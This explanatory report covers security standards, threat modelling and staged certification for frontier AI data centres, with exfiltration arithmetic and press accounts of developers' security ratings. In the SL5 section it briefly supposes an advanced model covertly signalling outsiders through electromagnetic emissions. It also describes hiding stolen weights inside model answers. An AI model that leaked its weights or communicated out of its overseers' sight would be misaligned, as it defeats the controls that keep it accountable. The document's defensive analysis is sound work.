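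NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (July 2026) describes a reference architecture for AI data centres and then analyses threats and security gaps, using supercomputing systems as the comparison, according to Mondaq's legal summary *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. The advantage of this order is that each threat concerns a component that exists. However, analysing the data centres companies already build is more likely to reveal gaps in the usual design than to lead to a different one. NIST took comments until 25 September 2026, so the final version may differ.

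### Buildings and chips take years to obtain

Thiergart and colleagues limited their first draft of the SL5 standard to requirements that they argue a developer can't add at short notice, such as constructing facilities, procuring hardware and developing the organisation's own capabilities. They want a developer to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Six months is far too short to build a shielded facility or design a chip, so most of the work has to come before the decision.

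Delay matters most for chips, because security features in an AI accelerator take years to develop. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want developers to approach chip vendors while they are still working on the architecture. Customers can't influence a vendor's product plans once they are fixed. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from IAPS, which also published the paper by Ee and colleagues, likewise studies how decisions about planning, construction and operation affect security. It finds that current data-centre projects are not on track to withstand attacks by nation states.

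Long construction times seem to favour choosing the architecture first. A developer that orders a building in 2026 can't know which software flaws attackers will exploit in 2029, or how much AI tools will help them. If it waits for a detailed threat analysis, it will order the building too late.

The SL5 draft shows why the developer still needs some threat analysis at the start. It bases its building rules on ICD 705, the US government's requirements for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. Which of those requirements apply depends on whether the developer is mainly worried about theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also about sabotage, theft of algorithmic know-how, and models acting on their own. For example, soundproofing matters for know-how because an engineer can give away a training method in conversation, but terabytes of weights are too large to leak that way.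 A developer that adds know-how to its threat model after construction may have to rebuild walls.

The developer therefore needs a fairly rough threat analysis early on, covering which assets it will protect, how strong an attacker it expects, and whether its own staff and models count as possible attackers. The details it can't know, such as which flaw an attacker will use, mostly affect software that it can replace later.

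A developer could skip the analysis and build to the highest standard everywhere, but Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would need tens of billions of dollars. Nevo, who worked on RAND's 2024 study, recommends that the United States develop the tools for SL5 now, even if it does not deploy all of them immediately.

### Refining the threat model along with the design

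In an iterative process, the team first identifies the assets, the losses the developer cannot accept and the strongest attacker the developer intends to withstand. The team then ranks its design decisions by how hard they are to reverse and uses this rough threat model to settle those that are hardest to reverse. Once a design exists, the team searches it for new attack paths and updates the threat model.

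This last step matters because defences create new targets. The SL5 draft, for example, limits how fast data can leave the protected area that holds the weights. Larger transfers to other sites must use encrypted physical media. The disks, couriers and encryption keys then become targets, and a threat list written before the limit existed would probably have omitted them. Similarly, requiring two people to approve access to the weights makes the approval software worth attacking.

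OpenPRoT, an open-source project that writes firmware for hardware roots of trust, splits threat analysis between itself and the companies that use its firmware. Its *Threat Model* defines the assets, such as cryptographic keys and the counters that prevent a return to older firmware. It also defines the attacker profile, which ranges from a layman to an expert with custom-made equipment and uses a rating method from smart-card evaluation. Each company that puts the firmware on its own hardware must then analyse that implementation and record, for every threat, the assets affected, the countermeasures and the results of checking them. This keeps the shared part the same across products and leaves the detailed part to the people who know the hardware.

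Others propose a similar sequence for whole data centres. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, has the group clarify the threat, identify the gap in current defences and then build prototypes. Nevo wants small pilot facilities that run trained models but do not train new ones, so engineers can solve design problems before full-scale construction.

A developer can also weaken the threat model to fit what it has already built. If its engineers discover an attack path after construction that would be expensive to close, editing the document is much cheaper than altering the building. A reviewer therefore needs to see the earlier versions of the threat model and the reasons for each change.

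### An illustrative calculation

Outbound bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the machines that hold the weights, is an example of what a coarse threat model can settle. Suppose, for illustration, that the weights take up 1 TB (8 trillion bits) and an attacker already controls the serving machines. The time to copy the weights out is their size divided by the outbound rate.

| Outbound rate available to the attacker | Time to copy 1 TB |
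|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s, a fast data-centre link | 80 seconds |
| 400 kB/s, all the answers that the service sends its customers | About 29 days |
| 1 Mbit/s, a strict limit | About 93 days |

At 100 Gbit/s, an attacker can steal the weights before anyone can respond to an alarm. The 1 Mbit/s limit would slow the theft, but the service could not work under it because it sends 400 kB/s (3.2 Mbit/s) of answers. The developer can't set the limit below what its customers need, so the attacker can hide the weights in the answers and finish in about a month.

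Ryan Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposed limits of this kind in February 2024. Their effect does not depend on how the attacker got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the example of a data centre that lets out only 10 GB, from which an adversary can steal at most 10 GB by any method. This holds only for data that passes through the limited link, so someone who carries a disk out of the building avoids the limit.

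*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) states the threat model more exactly. The attacker fully controls the server that runs the model and works with an accomplice outside. The paper excludes physical theft, uploads from a developer's laptop, and signals hidden in the timing of responses. The size of the weights helps the defender, as does knowing that normal traffic is mostly text. The attacker benefits because users expect to make a huge number of requests every day.

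The figure of 29 days could be much too high or much too low, depending on four things:

- **Share of the traffic.** An attacker who takes all 400 kB/s leaves customers with no answers, and the operator will notice. An attacker who takes 1 per cent needs about eight years.
- **Size of the copy.** *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) finds that compression can shorten a theft from months to days. A copy a quarter of the original size would leave in about a week.
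- **Size of the service.** *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post about a paper by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, roughly estimates that OpenAI produces 1 TB of text a day. That much traffic could carry out the weights in this example in a single day.
- **Number of sites.** If ten sites each send 400 kB/s and the attacker controls them all, each can leak a different tenth of the weights, and the theft takes about three days. If the ten sites share the original 400 kB/s between them, an attacker who controls only one needs about 290 days.

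Longer thefts also give the defender more chances to notice. If the defender has, for example, a 5 per cent chance of detecting the theft on any given day, the attacker stays hidden for *d* days with probability 0.95^*d*, which is about 70 per cent for a week, 23 per cent for 29 days and under 1 per cent for 93 days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* also assumes a fixed daily chance of detection, though the real chance probably changes over time.

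Several design choices follow from the calculation. The machines that hold the weights should sit behind one outbound link with a data limit built into the hardware. Backups, logs and copies for other sites need a separate, guarded route because they are too large for that link. Any work that needs direct access to the weights, such as further training, has to happen inside the protected area. Some of these choices are much harder to make late than others.

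| Design choice | What it costs to change late |
|---|---|
| One limited outbound link | Engineers must rewire the site and move every system that relied on the fast network |
| Space for work that needs the weights | The protected area may be too small for the research teams and their machines |
| Training spread across several sites | Sites behind strict limits may be unable to exchange data fast enough, so the developer may need one larger site |
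| Image or video services | The outputs are much larger than text, so the developer must raise the limit or run the service elsewhere |
| Compressing answers before they leave | A software change |
| Alarm thresholds and limits on each customer | A change of settings |

Thiergart and colleagues also assume that the weights are much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary, and they require other controls where this is not true. They suggest ways to reduce the outbound data, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves. Text is generally easier to compress than weights, so compression helps the defender more than the table above might suggest. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes a bigger change, in which the most capable model answers only short questions from a weaker model, and the weaker model writes the full reply. A product built this way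 works quite differently from an ordinary chatbot, so a developer would want to know about the approach before designing the product.

Developers have started to limit outbound bandwidth. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, from May 2025, described "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the secure environments that hold its model weights.

The calculation needed only three facts about the threat: the size of the asset, the attacker's control of the servers, and the time the defender needs to respond. It did not need the attacker's nationality or the flaw used to get in. A control catalogue, however, would not have been enough. NIST's catalogue includes a control for preventing exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of a system, but it offers a range of techniques, including traffic analysis and checks on data formats. A developer could choose monitoring software, keep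 its 100 Gbit/s link and reasonably claim to have the control in place.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (4 August 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to a whole facility. It proposes a data centre for inference (running trained models) that should meet SL5 and protect its models from the most advanced nation states.

The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which are links that physically carry data in only one direction. One example is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. A diode pointing inwards can deliver questions and new weights without giving an attacker a way to send anything back through it. But the customer still needs answers, so there must also be a way out, and the bandwidth calculation applies to that exit.

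RAND also relies on formal methods, in which engineers write a mathematical specification and prove that a component meets it. Unlike a test, a proof can cover every possible input. Proof is practical here because the facility has few features and the operator rarely changes them. But a proof covers only the property the engineers specified, and only as far as their mathematical description matches the real equipment. For example, proving that a protocol never sends the weights to the wrong partition does not rule out a leak through the machine's electrical emissions.

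The design supports parts of all three positions. RAND specified the attacker and the assets at the start, and its stated aims are to protect the confidentiality and integrity of the weights, algorithms and inference data. Engineers need such aims before they can prove anything, because a proof requires an exact statement of what must never happen. But much of the protection comes from minimal features, fixed software and restricted physical access, which are general principles that would help against almost any attacker.

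*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a March 2026 presentation by Comer and Young, describes how they planned an AI data centre to withstand attack by a nation state. They used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method that starts with the losses a system must avoid and works towards the behaviour that could cause them. They call "Goals and Losses First" strategy and "Threat First" tactics.

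They began with a list of process steps and a generic architecture, removed every step and feature they could do without, defined how the remaining parts must behave, and then repeated the process. Their five main decisions were:

- The service can respond with delays and need not always be available.
- The software is fixed and has no networking.
- The design is custom-made for a single purpose.
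- Few physical items may enter.
- Few people work on site.

Comer and Young place losses before threats, but their brief already included a state attacker, which explains why they accepted such severe restrictions. Their method is closer to the iterative approach than that ordering suggests. The decision about availability is especially important because a service that can tolerate delay doesn't need staff or a live connection to fix every fault immediately, which removes many ways for an attacker to get in. Thiergart and colleagues count availability among their security objectives, so two designs that both aim at SL5 could differ on whether the service has to keep running.

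Because the software in RAND's design is fixed, an operator can't quickly patch a flaw discovered after installation. RAND says that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A commercial assistant that browses the web and changes every few weeks would not fit these restrictions. The design therefore gives good evidence that early threat analysis works when the purpose is narrow, but much weaker evidence about ordinary commercial deployments.

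RAND's design is also still a proposal. RAND believes developers could build the facility today with proven technologies, and recommends detailed design work and prototypes next. Nevo wrote earlier that no existing facility or security plan could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. RAND's belief is compatible with this because the design gives up much of that use.

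### Does early threat modelling work better?

There is little direct evidence. Comer and Young report that their method helped executives agree on a strategy, and describe the time saved as "2 days vs 2 months". The figure comes from one project, described by advocates of the method, and the slides give no measurements to support it. They also say that accurate results required subject experts, and that significant departures from the standard process required a facilitator. The people involved may therefore account for as much of the speed as the order of the steps.

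Supporters of early threat analysis often cite the common belief in software engineering that a flaw costs far more to fix the later a team finds it. The evidence for this is less clear. *Are delayed issues harder to resolve?* (Menzies et al., 2017) examined 171 software projects and found that problems did not consistently take more effort to fix in later phases. But developers can usually correct software defects by editing code, so these results are of little use in judging how hard it is to fix a building with the wrong shielding or a chip without the right security feature.

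A good test would give similar teams the same brief, have some analyse threats before designing and others afterwards, and then have skilled attackers test the results. Even that would measure only resistance to the attacks they tried. For frontier data centres, such an experiment would be extremely expensive, and there are too few facilities for a useful statistical comparison.

Construction times and simple arithmetic therefore make a strong case for early threat analysis when choices are expensive to reverse. For software and settings, the order probably matters much less, as long as someone does the analysis before the deployment goes into use.

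### Who should write the threat list?

An evaluator can't easily tell whether the threat analysis came before the architecture. The links in the Common Criteria chain are logical, so a complete set looks the same whether the vendor wrote the threats at the beginning or the end. One warning sign is an assumption that rules out an awkward threat. For example, if a developer has already rented machines that the provider's technicians can open, it is convenient to assume that the technicians are honest.

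Common Criteria partly addresses this with protection profiles, which are reusable statements of the threats, assumptions and requirements for a type of product. Governments or groups of buyers can write one before any vendor designs a product to meet it. A profile for frontier deployments could specify the assets to protect, the class of attacker to defend against, and how to treat insiders, cloud providers and the model itself. Developers could then add threats to the profile but not remove any.

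The profile could also omit a threat, and every certificate based on it would then have the same gap. Someone would have to revise the profile as new attacks appeared and decide whether buildings certified under the old version still qualified.

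## Which security standards exist for frontier AI?

In December 2026, a certifying body that wanted to test a frontier deployment could choose from several documents, but none covered the whole deployment against a state attacker. RAND had published a control set for level 3, the SL5 Task Force had published part of a standard for level 5, and NIST had released draft guidance on AI data centres. Developers already held general security certificates that any software company can get.

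Most of the new documents build on NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53. Each control in it is a short instruction, often with a blank for the organisation to fill in. One control, for example, requires the organisation to prevent exfiltration and to test its defences, but leaves the frequency of testing blank. An overlay fills in some of the blanks for a particular kind of system. A companion volume, SP 800-53A, lists which records to examine, whom to interview and what to test when assessing each control. Auditors who know these procedures could start assessing systems against an overlay much sooner than against an entirely new standard.

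### RAND's control set for level 3

RAND published its 262 controls for level 3 on 25 August 2026. They counter 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible for organised criminals and insiders. A developer can add the controls in stages, which should take six to 12 months.

NIST sets its baselines by how much harm a breach would do, so a system with very sensitive data gets the high baseline regardless of who might attack it. RAND instead started from the attacks and chose controls to counter them, so when a developer asks to skip a control, an evaluator can look up which attack it counters and check whether anything else would stop that attack.

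RAND's set is meant to protect model weights, so passing it would not show that customer data or training runs are safe. RAND is also a research institute with no power to certify anyone. A certifying body would have to adopt the set, decide which failures should rule out a certificate, and train evaluators to apply it consistently.

Two other documents link controls to threats. A separate 2026 RAND guide lists controls for model weights, such as encryption and restricted access, beside the threats they reduce, which include model theft and supply chain attacks. The *SAFEAI Full Report* from MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, describes how to choose NIST controls based on AI-specific threats. Both documents can help a certifying body find gaps in a list of controls. They are less useful for setting a security level, because "model theft" could mean theft by a freelance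 hacker or by an intelligence agency, and encryption that stops the hacker may not stop the agency.

### The SL5 draft

The SL5 Task Force released version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026 and updated it on 4 June. Thiergart and colleagues count 43 controls in 10 families.

| Family | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System and communications protection | 11 | No connection from the protected network to any outside network |
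| Supply chain risk management | 9 | Test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery |
| System and services acquisition | 5 | Write security features into contracts for chips |
| System and information integrity | 5 | Run only signed code on accelerators that handle the weights |
| Access control | 4 | Require two people to authorise operations on the weights |
| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | Fit interlocking double doors at every entrance |
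| Personnel security | 3 | Screen staff again at fixed intervals |
| Configuration management | 1 | Block all software that is not on an approved list |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | Make accelerators prove their identity before they exchange data |
| Program management | 1 | Run an insider threat programme |

The 43 controls in version 0.1 deliberately cover only measures with long lead times, so a developer could meet all of them and still be far from SL5. Ten of the controls mostly refer to NIST's existing guidance on supply chains. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the full standard on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's level for cloud systems that hold secret information.

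The design places weight enclaves inside an air-gapped network. This network has no connection to outside networks, although it can link several of the developer's own sites. The enclaves hold the weights and the systems that need direct access to them for training, running or studying the model. Each enclave must fit within a single facility, and no network may connect one enclave directly to another.

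Engineers must test and sign code before running it inside an enclave, so they can't develop it there interactively. Experiments designed by an AI model run elsewhere on the protected network, in confined machines with few privileges. This lets most research move quickly, but any experiment that needs the weights has to wait for testing and signing.

Everything on the network sits in "Red Zones", which are rooms built to US intelligence standards with no wireless devices and, unless safety rules require them, no windows. Racks that process the weights need a second layer of shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. One reason is that spies can recover secrets from the signals equipment leaks. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might vary these signals to communicate with someone outside.

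Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies, so a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. Enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone must also travel through hardened, alarmed conduit. The usual rule for intelligence facilities requires such conduit only for unencrypted traffic.

Staff fall into five sensitivity levels. People at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Everyone else, including a vendor's repair technician, needs an escort throughout the visit. Two authorised people must always be present. The developer rescreens staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

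Besides staff vetting and the detection of poisoned data, Thiergart and colleagues leave several questions open:

- **Links between sites.** They don't know whether any long-distance connection can withstand a top state attacker, even with several encryption devices in a row. If it can't, developers would have to carry large transfers on physical media, which might rule out training one model across several sites.
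- **Chips.** Accelerators that meet the requirements may not be available in time.
- **Privacy law.** Laws in California and Illinois may restrict the monitoring that the standard expects of staff, and it is unclear how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard.
- **Accreditation.** The developer's own chief security officer or site security manager approves the facility, where a government body would approve an intelligence facility. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

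The last question matters most for certification. A security officer who refuses to approve a building may delay their employer's most valuable project. An independent certifying body could take over approvals without any change to the building rules.

### From a threat to a test

In the SL5 draft, control SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", addresses an attacker who controls the machines that run the model and tries to send the weights out over the network. For this control, Thiergart and colleagues specify a hardware limit on the rate at which data can leave an enclave. They also call for traffic accounting, monitoring for hidden data and a team that responds to alarms, but the hardware limit is the protection that should hold when the others fail.

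An evaluator could test the control in five steps:

1. List every outbound path from the enclave, including management and maintenance connections, and confirm that each one passes through the limiter.
2. Inspect the limiter and check that nobody can change its rate from inside the enclave.
3. Send dummy data out from a machine in the enclave, over several paths at once, and measure how much arrives.
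4. Divide the size of the smallest useful copy of the weights by the measured rate, which gives the time a theft would take.
5. Check whether the monitoring team noticed the test.

The fourth step needs a pass mark, which the draft doesn't give. Thiergart and colleagues tell developers to set it based on the model's size and their own threat model, and they list the exact thresholds among their open questions. They also let developers decide how often to test.

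Suppose the smallest useful copy of a model is 0.5 TB (4 trillion bits). A developer that wants a theft to take at least a year must limit the link to about 127 kbit/s. Another developer might accept a week and allow 6.6 Mbit/s. Both could claim to meet SC-7(10). A certifying body would need to set a minimum theft time, or certificates for the same control would mean very different things.

### No control set for level 4

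Neither RAND nor the SL5 Task Force has published a control set for SL4, the level meant to withstand the standard operations of leading state agencies. Such operations are far more common than top-priority ones, so SL4 may be the most useful level for a developer worried about foreign intelligence services.

A certifying body has some material to work with. RAND's 2024 study included preliminary benchmark systems for all five levels, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. *AI Integrity* (2026), a proposal for defending models against backdoors and hidden loyalties, recommends that NIST write voluntary standards with a tier for SL4 attackers. This tier would protect a model's integrity, so it would not replace a standard for preventing theft.

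An SL4 set of controls could start with RAND's 262 controls and add protection against the attacks that only state agencies are likely to manage. Many of the existing controls would also have to become stricter, because a state agency uses ordinary techniques, such as stolen passwords and software flaws, with more skill and patience than a criminal gang.

Without an SL4 standard, a developer that has reached SL3 has no intermediate target that an outsider could check. The next published target, SL5, involves shielded buildings and new chips. IST, the institute behind the Task Force, thinks developers on their present course will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research.

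### NIST's drafts for AI

NIST's draft SP 800-239 is the closest document to an official US standard for AI data centres, but it is mainly an analysis. It covers the computing environment, meaning access, management, computation and storage. According to Mondaq, NIST discusses insiders and compromised suppliers as threats but leaves staff, supply chains, buildings, power and cooling to a related project. A certifying body would therefore need more than this document to assess the risk from staff with physical access, such as a technician with a key to the server room.

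The draft treats security as a shared responsibility of the data centre's operator, its tenants and the model's owner, with more emphasis on the operator. This matters for rented machines, where each company might assume another is responsible for a control. NIST also warns that training across several data centres can expose traffic to interception on public networks. Thiergart and colleagues propose much stricter rules to address the same risk.

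NIST is also writing control overlays for AI systems. In November 2025 it described them as a planned series and offered a concept paper. The overlays are meant to cover specific parts of a system, such as training data, model weights and configuration settings, so testing a system against them should be easier than testing it against SP 800-239.

The overlays were not final at that date, and SP 800-239 was still a draft in September 2026, so anyone using either should check for a later version. Both are voluntary for private companies. But Mondaq notes that federal contracts have made earlier NIST publications, including SP 800-53, compulsory, so a voluntary document can become a condition of selling to the government.

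The private sector has moved faster on audit instructions. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* on 22 June 2026. It gives auditors procedures for checking companies that develop, train and distribute models against the Alliance's list of AI controls.

### The certificates developers already hold

Frontier developers already pass outside assessments. Anthropic announced its ISO 42001 certification in January 2025, and OpenAI has advertised a SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certification to business customers. In 2025, US agencies could use Anthropic's models through an Amazon service with FedRAMP High authorisation. That authorisation covers Amazon's service but not Anthropic's own research network.

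| Assessment | What the outsider checks | Why it gives limited assurance about weights |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | An accounting firm examines whether the company's controls meet general criteria for security and any other categories the company selects | The company describes its own system and designs its own controls |
| ISO 27001 | A certifying body checks that the company identifies and manages its information security risks | The company sets the scope, assesses its own risks and may justify leaving controls out |
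| ISO 42001 | A certifying body checks how the company manages the development and use of AI | The standard is about responsible management, and theft is a small part of it |
| FedRAMP | An assessor tests a cloud service against a baseline from SP 800-53 | The baseline depends on the harm to government data, and the weights may be outside the boundary |

A company can hold all four without anyone having tested whether a criminal gang could steal its weights. The assessments are still useful because they show, for instance, that the company removes former employees' accounts and keeps records an evaluator can inspect.

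The standards were also written for ordinary data centres. FAI compared SP 800-53, ISO 27001, SOC 2 and other common standards with the needs of a facility that trains frontier models, and found gaps in several places:

- **Checkpoints.** During training, the system regularly saves a snapshot so that it can recover from a failure. Each snapshot is a portable copy of the model, but the standards don't treat it as a critical asset.
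- **Traffic between chips.** Firewalls usually inspect data that enters or leaves a facility. In a training cluster, most data moves between accelerators, over a network that has no comparable place to inspect it.
- **Management controllers.** These small computers let administrators restart servers or replace their firmware remotely. An attacker who takes over the management network could spread through the whole cluster.
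- **Monitoring.** Ordinary security monitoring may not keep up with the volume of data, and stopping a training run to investigate an alarm is expensive.
- **Leaked signals.** Outside classified facilities, data centre standards rarely include adequate protection against electromagnetic spying.

FAI considered only training facilities with one owner and one tenant, and expects other arrangements to complicate the problem. For now, it advises developers to start with NIST's high baseline, treat checkpoint storage and the management network as highly sensitive, and write down where the ordinary controls don't fit.

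IAPS reached a similar conclusion based on interviews with and comments from 21 experts. It found no security standard specifically for AI data centres and called for one to be introduced in phases, starting with current best practice and building up to protection against states. One reason it gives is that a private company will probably spend too little on preventing theft, because some of the harm falls on national security and the company's competitors. Governments could use a standard in purchasing and export rules, and insurers and investors could use it to compare companies.

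In July 2025, the European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the models with the greatest potential for harm. Developers who sign it must set a security goal that specifies which attackers their protections should withstand. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects. The goal must also account for what the model can do now and is likely to be able to do later.

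An evaluator can test a developer's protections against the attackers in the developer's own security goal, which SOC 2 and ISO 27001 don't provide for. But the code sets no minimum level on RAND's scale, so two developers with similar models could choose different goals. The wording also leaves some room to argue about whether a developer should "expect" a state attacker.

### Reported ratings for OpenAI and Anthropic

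On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the rating, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

One person criticised the companies on the record: Brianna Rosen, a former official at the White House National Security Council who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports her view that better protection would mean isolating systems, controlling suppliers more strictly and limiting staff access, all of which could slow development. Rosen is now head of research at IAPS, as World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足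 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* notes. IAPS campaigns for stronger standards, although this doesn't make her wrong.

The best evidence against Anthropic is its own August risk report. According to the Free Press Journal, Anthropic acknowledged there that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. It added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. The admission about insiders may affect Anthropic's level 3 rating, since RAND's level 3 covers insiders who act alone.

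After the article, Anthropic called the protection of the most powerful models a national security problem that needs cooperation between government and industry, and agreed that it required more investment. According to the Greek outlet Proto Thema, OpenAI replied that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. The Israeli outlet ynet reported that OpenAI had not immediately responded, so its reply may have come later. According to ynet, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work, and restricted the use of computers for development.

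The meaning of "just below level 3" is unclear because the press accounts don't identify the assessors or the controls they tested. RAND's 262 controls had been public for just over three months, and RAND expects a developer to need at least six months to implement them, so a company that began on the day of publication would not have finished. The assessors may have used the looser benchmarks from 2024. The rating also has no stated scope or date, so readers can't tell whether it covers every copy of the weights, including those on cloud providers' machines.

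ynet notes that the report contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models. This is only mildly reassuring, because advanced intrusions often go undiscovered for years.

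## What stages should certification go through?

Certifying in stages, with a separate decision and separate evidence at each stage, settles when evaluators check the controls, who acts on the results, and what happens when the developer releases its next model. A list of controls alone leaves these questions open. Regulators of aircraft, cars, nuclear plants and government cloud services already certify in stages, and frontier AI could borrow from all four.

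### How other schemes divide the work

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an aircraft's design, then the factory, then each individual aircraft. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes seven phases, from a briefing on the proposed aircraft to the type certificate (for the design) and the production certificate (for the factory). Before it issues a production certificate, the FAA audits the manufacturer's quality system, according to the FAA's *Production Certificates*. The manufacturer can then obtain an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft it builds "without further showing". This certificate authorises someone to fly that aircraft, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification of Aircraft*. The FAA can issue it quickly because it has already spent years on the design and the factory.

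UN Regulation No. 155, the car cybersecurity rule that the EU and Japan apply, certifies the manufacturer before approving its vehicles. An approval authority checks that the company has a working process for finding, treating and monitoring cyber risks, then issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. The company can then apply for approval of a vehicle type by showing that it used the process on that type. It must report on its monitoring at least once a year. If the process certificate lapses, the authority can withdraw approval from the vehicle types that relied on it.

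The traditional US route for licensing a nuclear plant has two steps. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission grants a construction permit based on the site and a preliminary design, and later an operating licence based on the final design and the plant itself. A company could therefore spend billions on a plant and then wait years for permission to run it. A newer route combines the two steps in one licence, which lists in advance the inspections and tests the finished plant must pass before the operator loads fuel.

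FedRAMP is the closest match to frontier AI because it assesses a running service that changes while customers use it. It rewrote most of its rules in 2026 to keep up with those changes.

### What the certificate attaches to

A frontier deployment has four parts that a certificate could cover, and they change at very different speeds.

| Unit | What the evaluator examines | How often it changes | Weakness if certified alone |
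|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Vetting, access rules, incident response | Over years | Good rules don't show that the staff of a particular server room follow them |
| Facility | Building, guards, outbound links, accelerators | Over years | Remote administrators may still reach the weights |
| Serving platform | Software that loads and runs the weights, encryption keys, monitoring | Weekly or faster | The developer may keep other copies elsewhere |
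| Model release | Size and location of the weights, the model's abilities and tools | Every few weeks or months | Evaluators would inspect the same building again for each release |

The better arrangement is to certify the organisation, facility and platform separately and to issue a short deployment certificate that depends on all three. The deployment certificate would name the version of each part and list every place that holds a copy of the weights. If the facility lost its certificate, every deployment there would lose its certificate too, much as a vehicle type can lose approval when the manufacturer's process certificate lapses.

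When developers rent machines, the cloud provider would hold the facility certificate, and several developers could rely on it. The evaluator of each platform would still have to check that the developer meets the conditions the facility certificate sets for tenants, because two sound certificates can still leave risks that neither covers.

### The seven stages

The stages below combine the four schemes. The developer submits the evidence at every stage, except where a cloud provider holds the certificate for its own building.

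| Stage | What the certifying body receives | Who decides | What failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope and threat model | The boundary, all locations of the weights, the attackers, the assumptions | Certifying body | The evaluation doesn't start |
| 2. Design review | The architecture, with each control linked to a threat | Certifying body, on the evaluator's advice | The developer changes the design before building or buying |
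| 3. Evaluation of what was built | The evaluator's report, based on access to the site, systems and staff | Certifying body | The developer fixes the faults and the evaluator tests again |
| 4. Authorisation to deploy | The certificate and a list of remaining weaknesses, which go to the party that bears the risk | That party, such as a government agency for its own data | The model stays in the smaller setting where it already runs |
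| 5. Continuous monitoring | Regular reports, results of automated checks, incident notices | Certifying body | The developer must follow a corrective plan with deadlines |
| 6. Re-evaluation after change | A description of the change and its effect on security | Certifying body for major changes | The change waits, or the developer reverses it |
| 7. Suspension and withdrawal | A corrective plan, or nothing | Certifying body | The developer can no longer claim certification and must secure or remove the weights |

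Certification should start with agreement on the scope and threat model, which stops a developer from narrowing the scope after an awkward finding. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) bases three hypothetical security regimes for AI developers on seven US ones. In the strictest, a developer registers its model with a government body and assesses itself. The government then assigns a risk tier, and developers in the upper tiers submit a security plan. Officials review the plan and inspect the site to see whether it matches the plan.

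**Design review.** Mistakes are cheapest to correct at this stage. The developer and the certifying body should also agree on the final tests here, as in the newer nuclear route. For example, they might agree that a theft over the network must take at least a year, and decide how the evaluator will measure this. Officials who have approved a design may be reluctant to reject the building made from it, so different people should do the later evaluation.

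**Evaluation of what was built.** The evidence used in an evaluation needs to be recent. FedRAMP's certification rules (2026) require a provider to submit an evidence package that it has checked within the previous seven days. For the three higher classes of certificate, the provider also needs an independent assessment completed within the previous three months. An assessor can update an older assessment by reviewing only what has changed since, but after nine months the provider needs a complete reassessment. The provider remains accountable for the accuracy of the package even if an outside firm wrote it.

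**Authorisation to deploy.** In 2026 FedRAMP began calling its approvals "certifications" instead of "authorizations". FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that too many people thought an authorisation meant the whole government had accepted the risk, when each agency has to decide for itself. Frontier AI also needs to separate certification from the decision to accept risk, but it is harder to settle who can make that decision. An agency can accept a risk to its own data, but stolen weights could harm people who never dealt with the developer, and no customer can accept that risk for them. Unless a law gives the decision to a regulator, the developer's own management makes it.

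**Continuous monitoring.** Cloud providers must now submit quarterly ongoing certification reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). The newer of FedRAMP's two routes, 20x, also requires at least two automated ways of checking each key security indicator for Class C (which corresponds to the old moderate level) and at least four for Class D, the highest. A frontier deployment could use the same approach, for instance by having a program send dummy data through the outbound link every day and record how much arrives.

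Mitch and colleagues propose that developers report serious incidents within 72 hours of discovering them and summarise smaller ones every quarter, including how long detection took. The false tip to the Philadelphia police was discovered 72 days after the event, and the 72-hour deadline would have started only then. A certifying body therefore has to test how well developers detect incidents, perhaps by staging some without warning.

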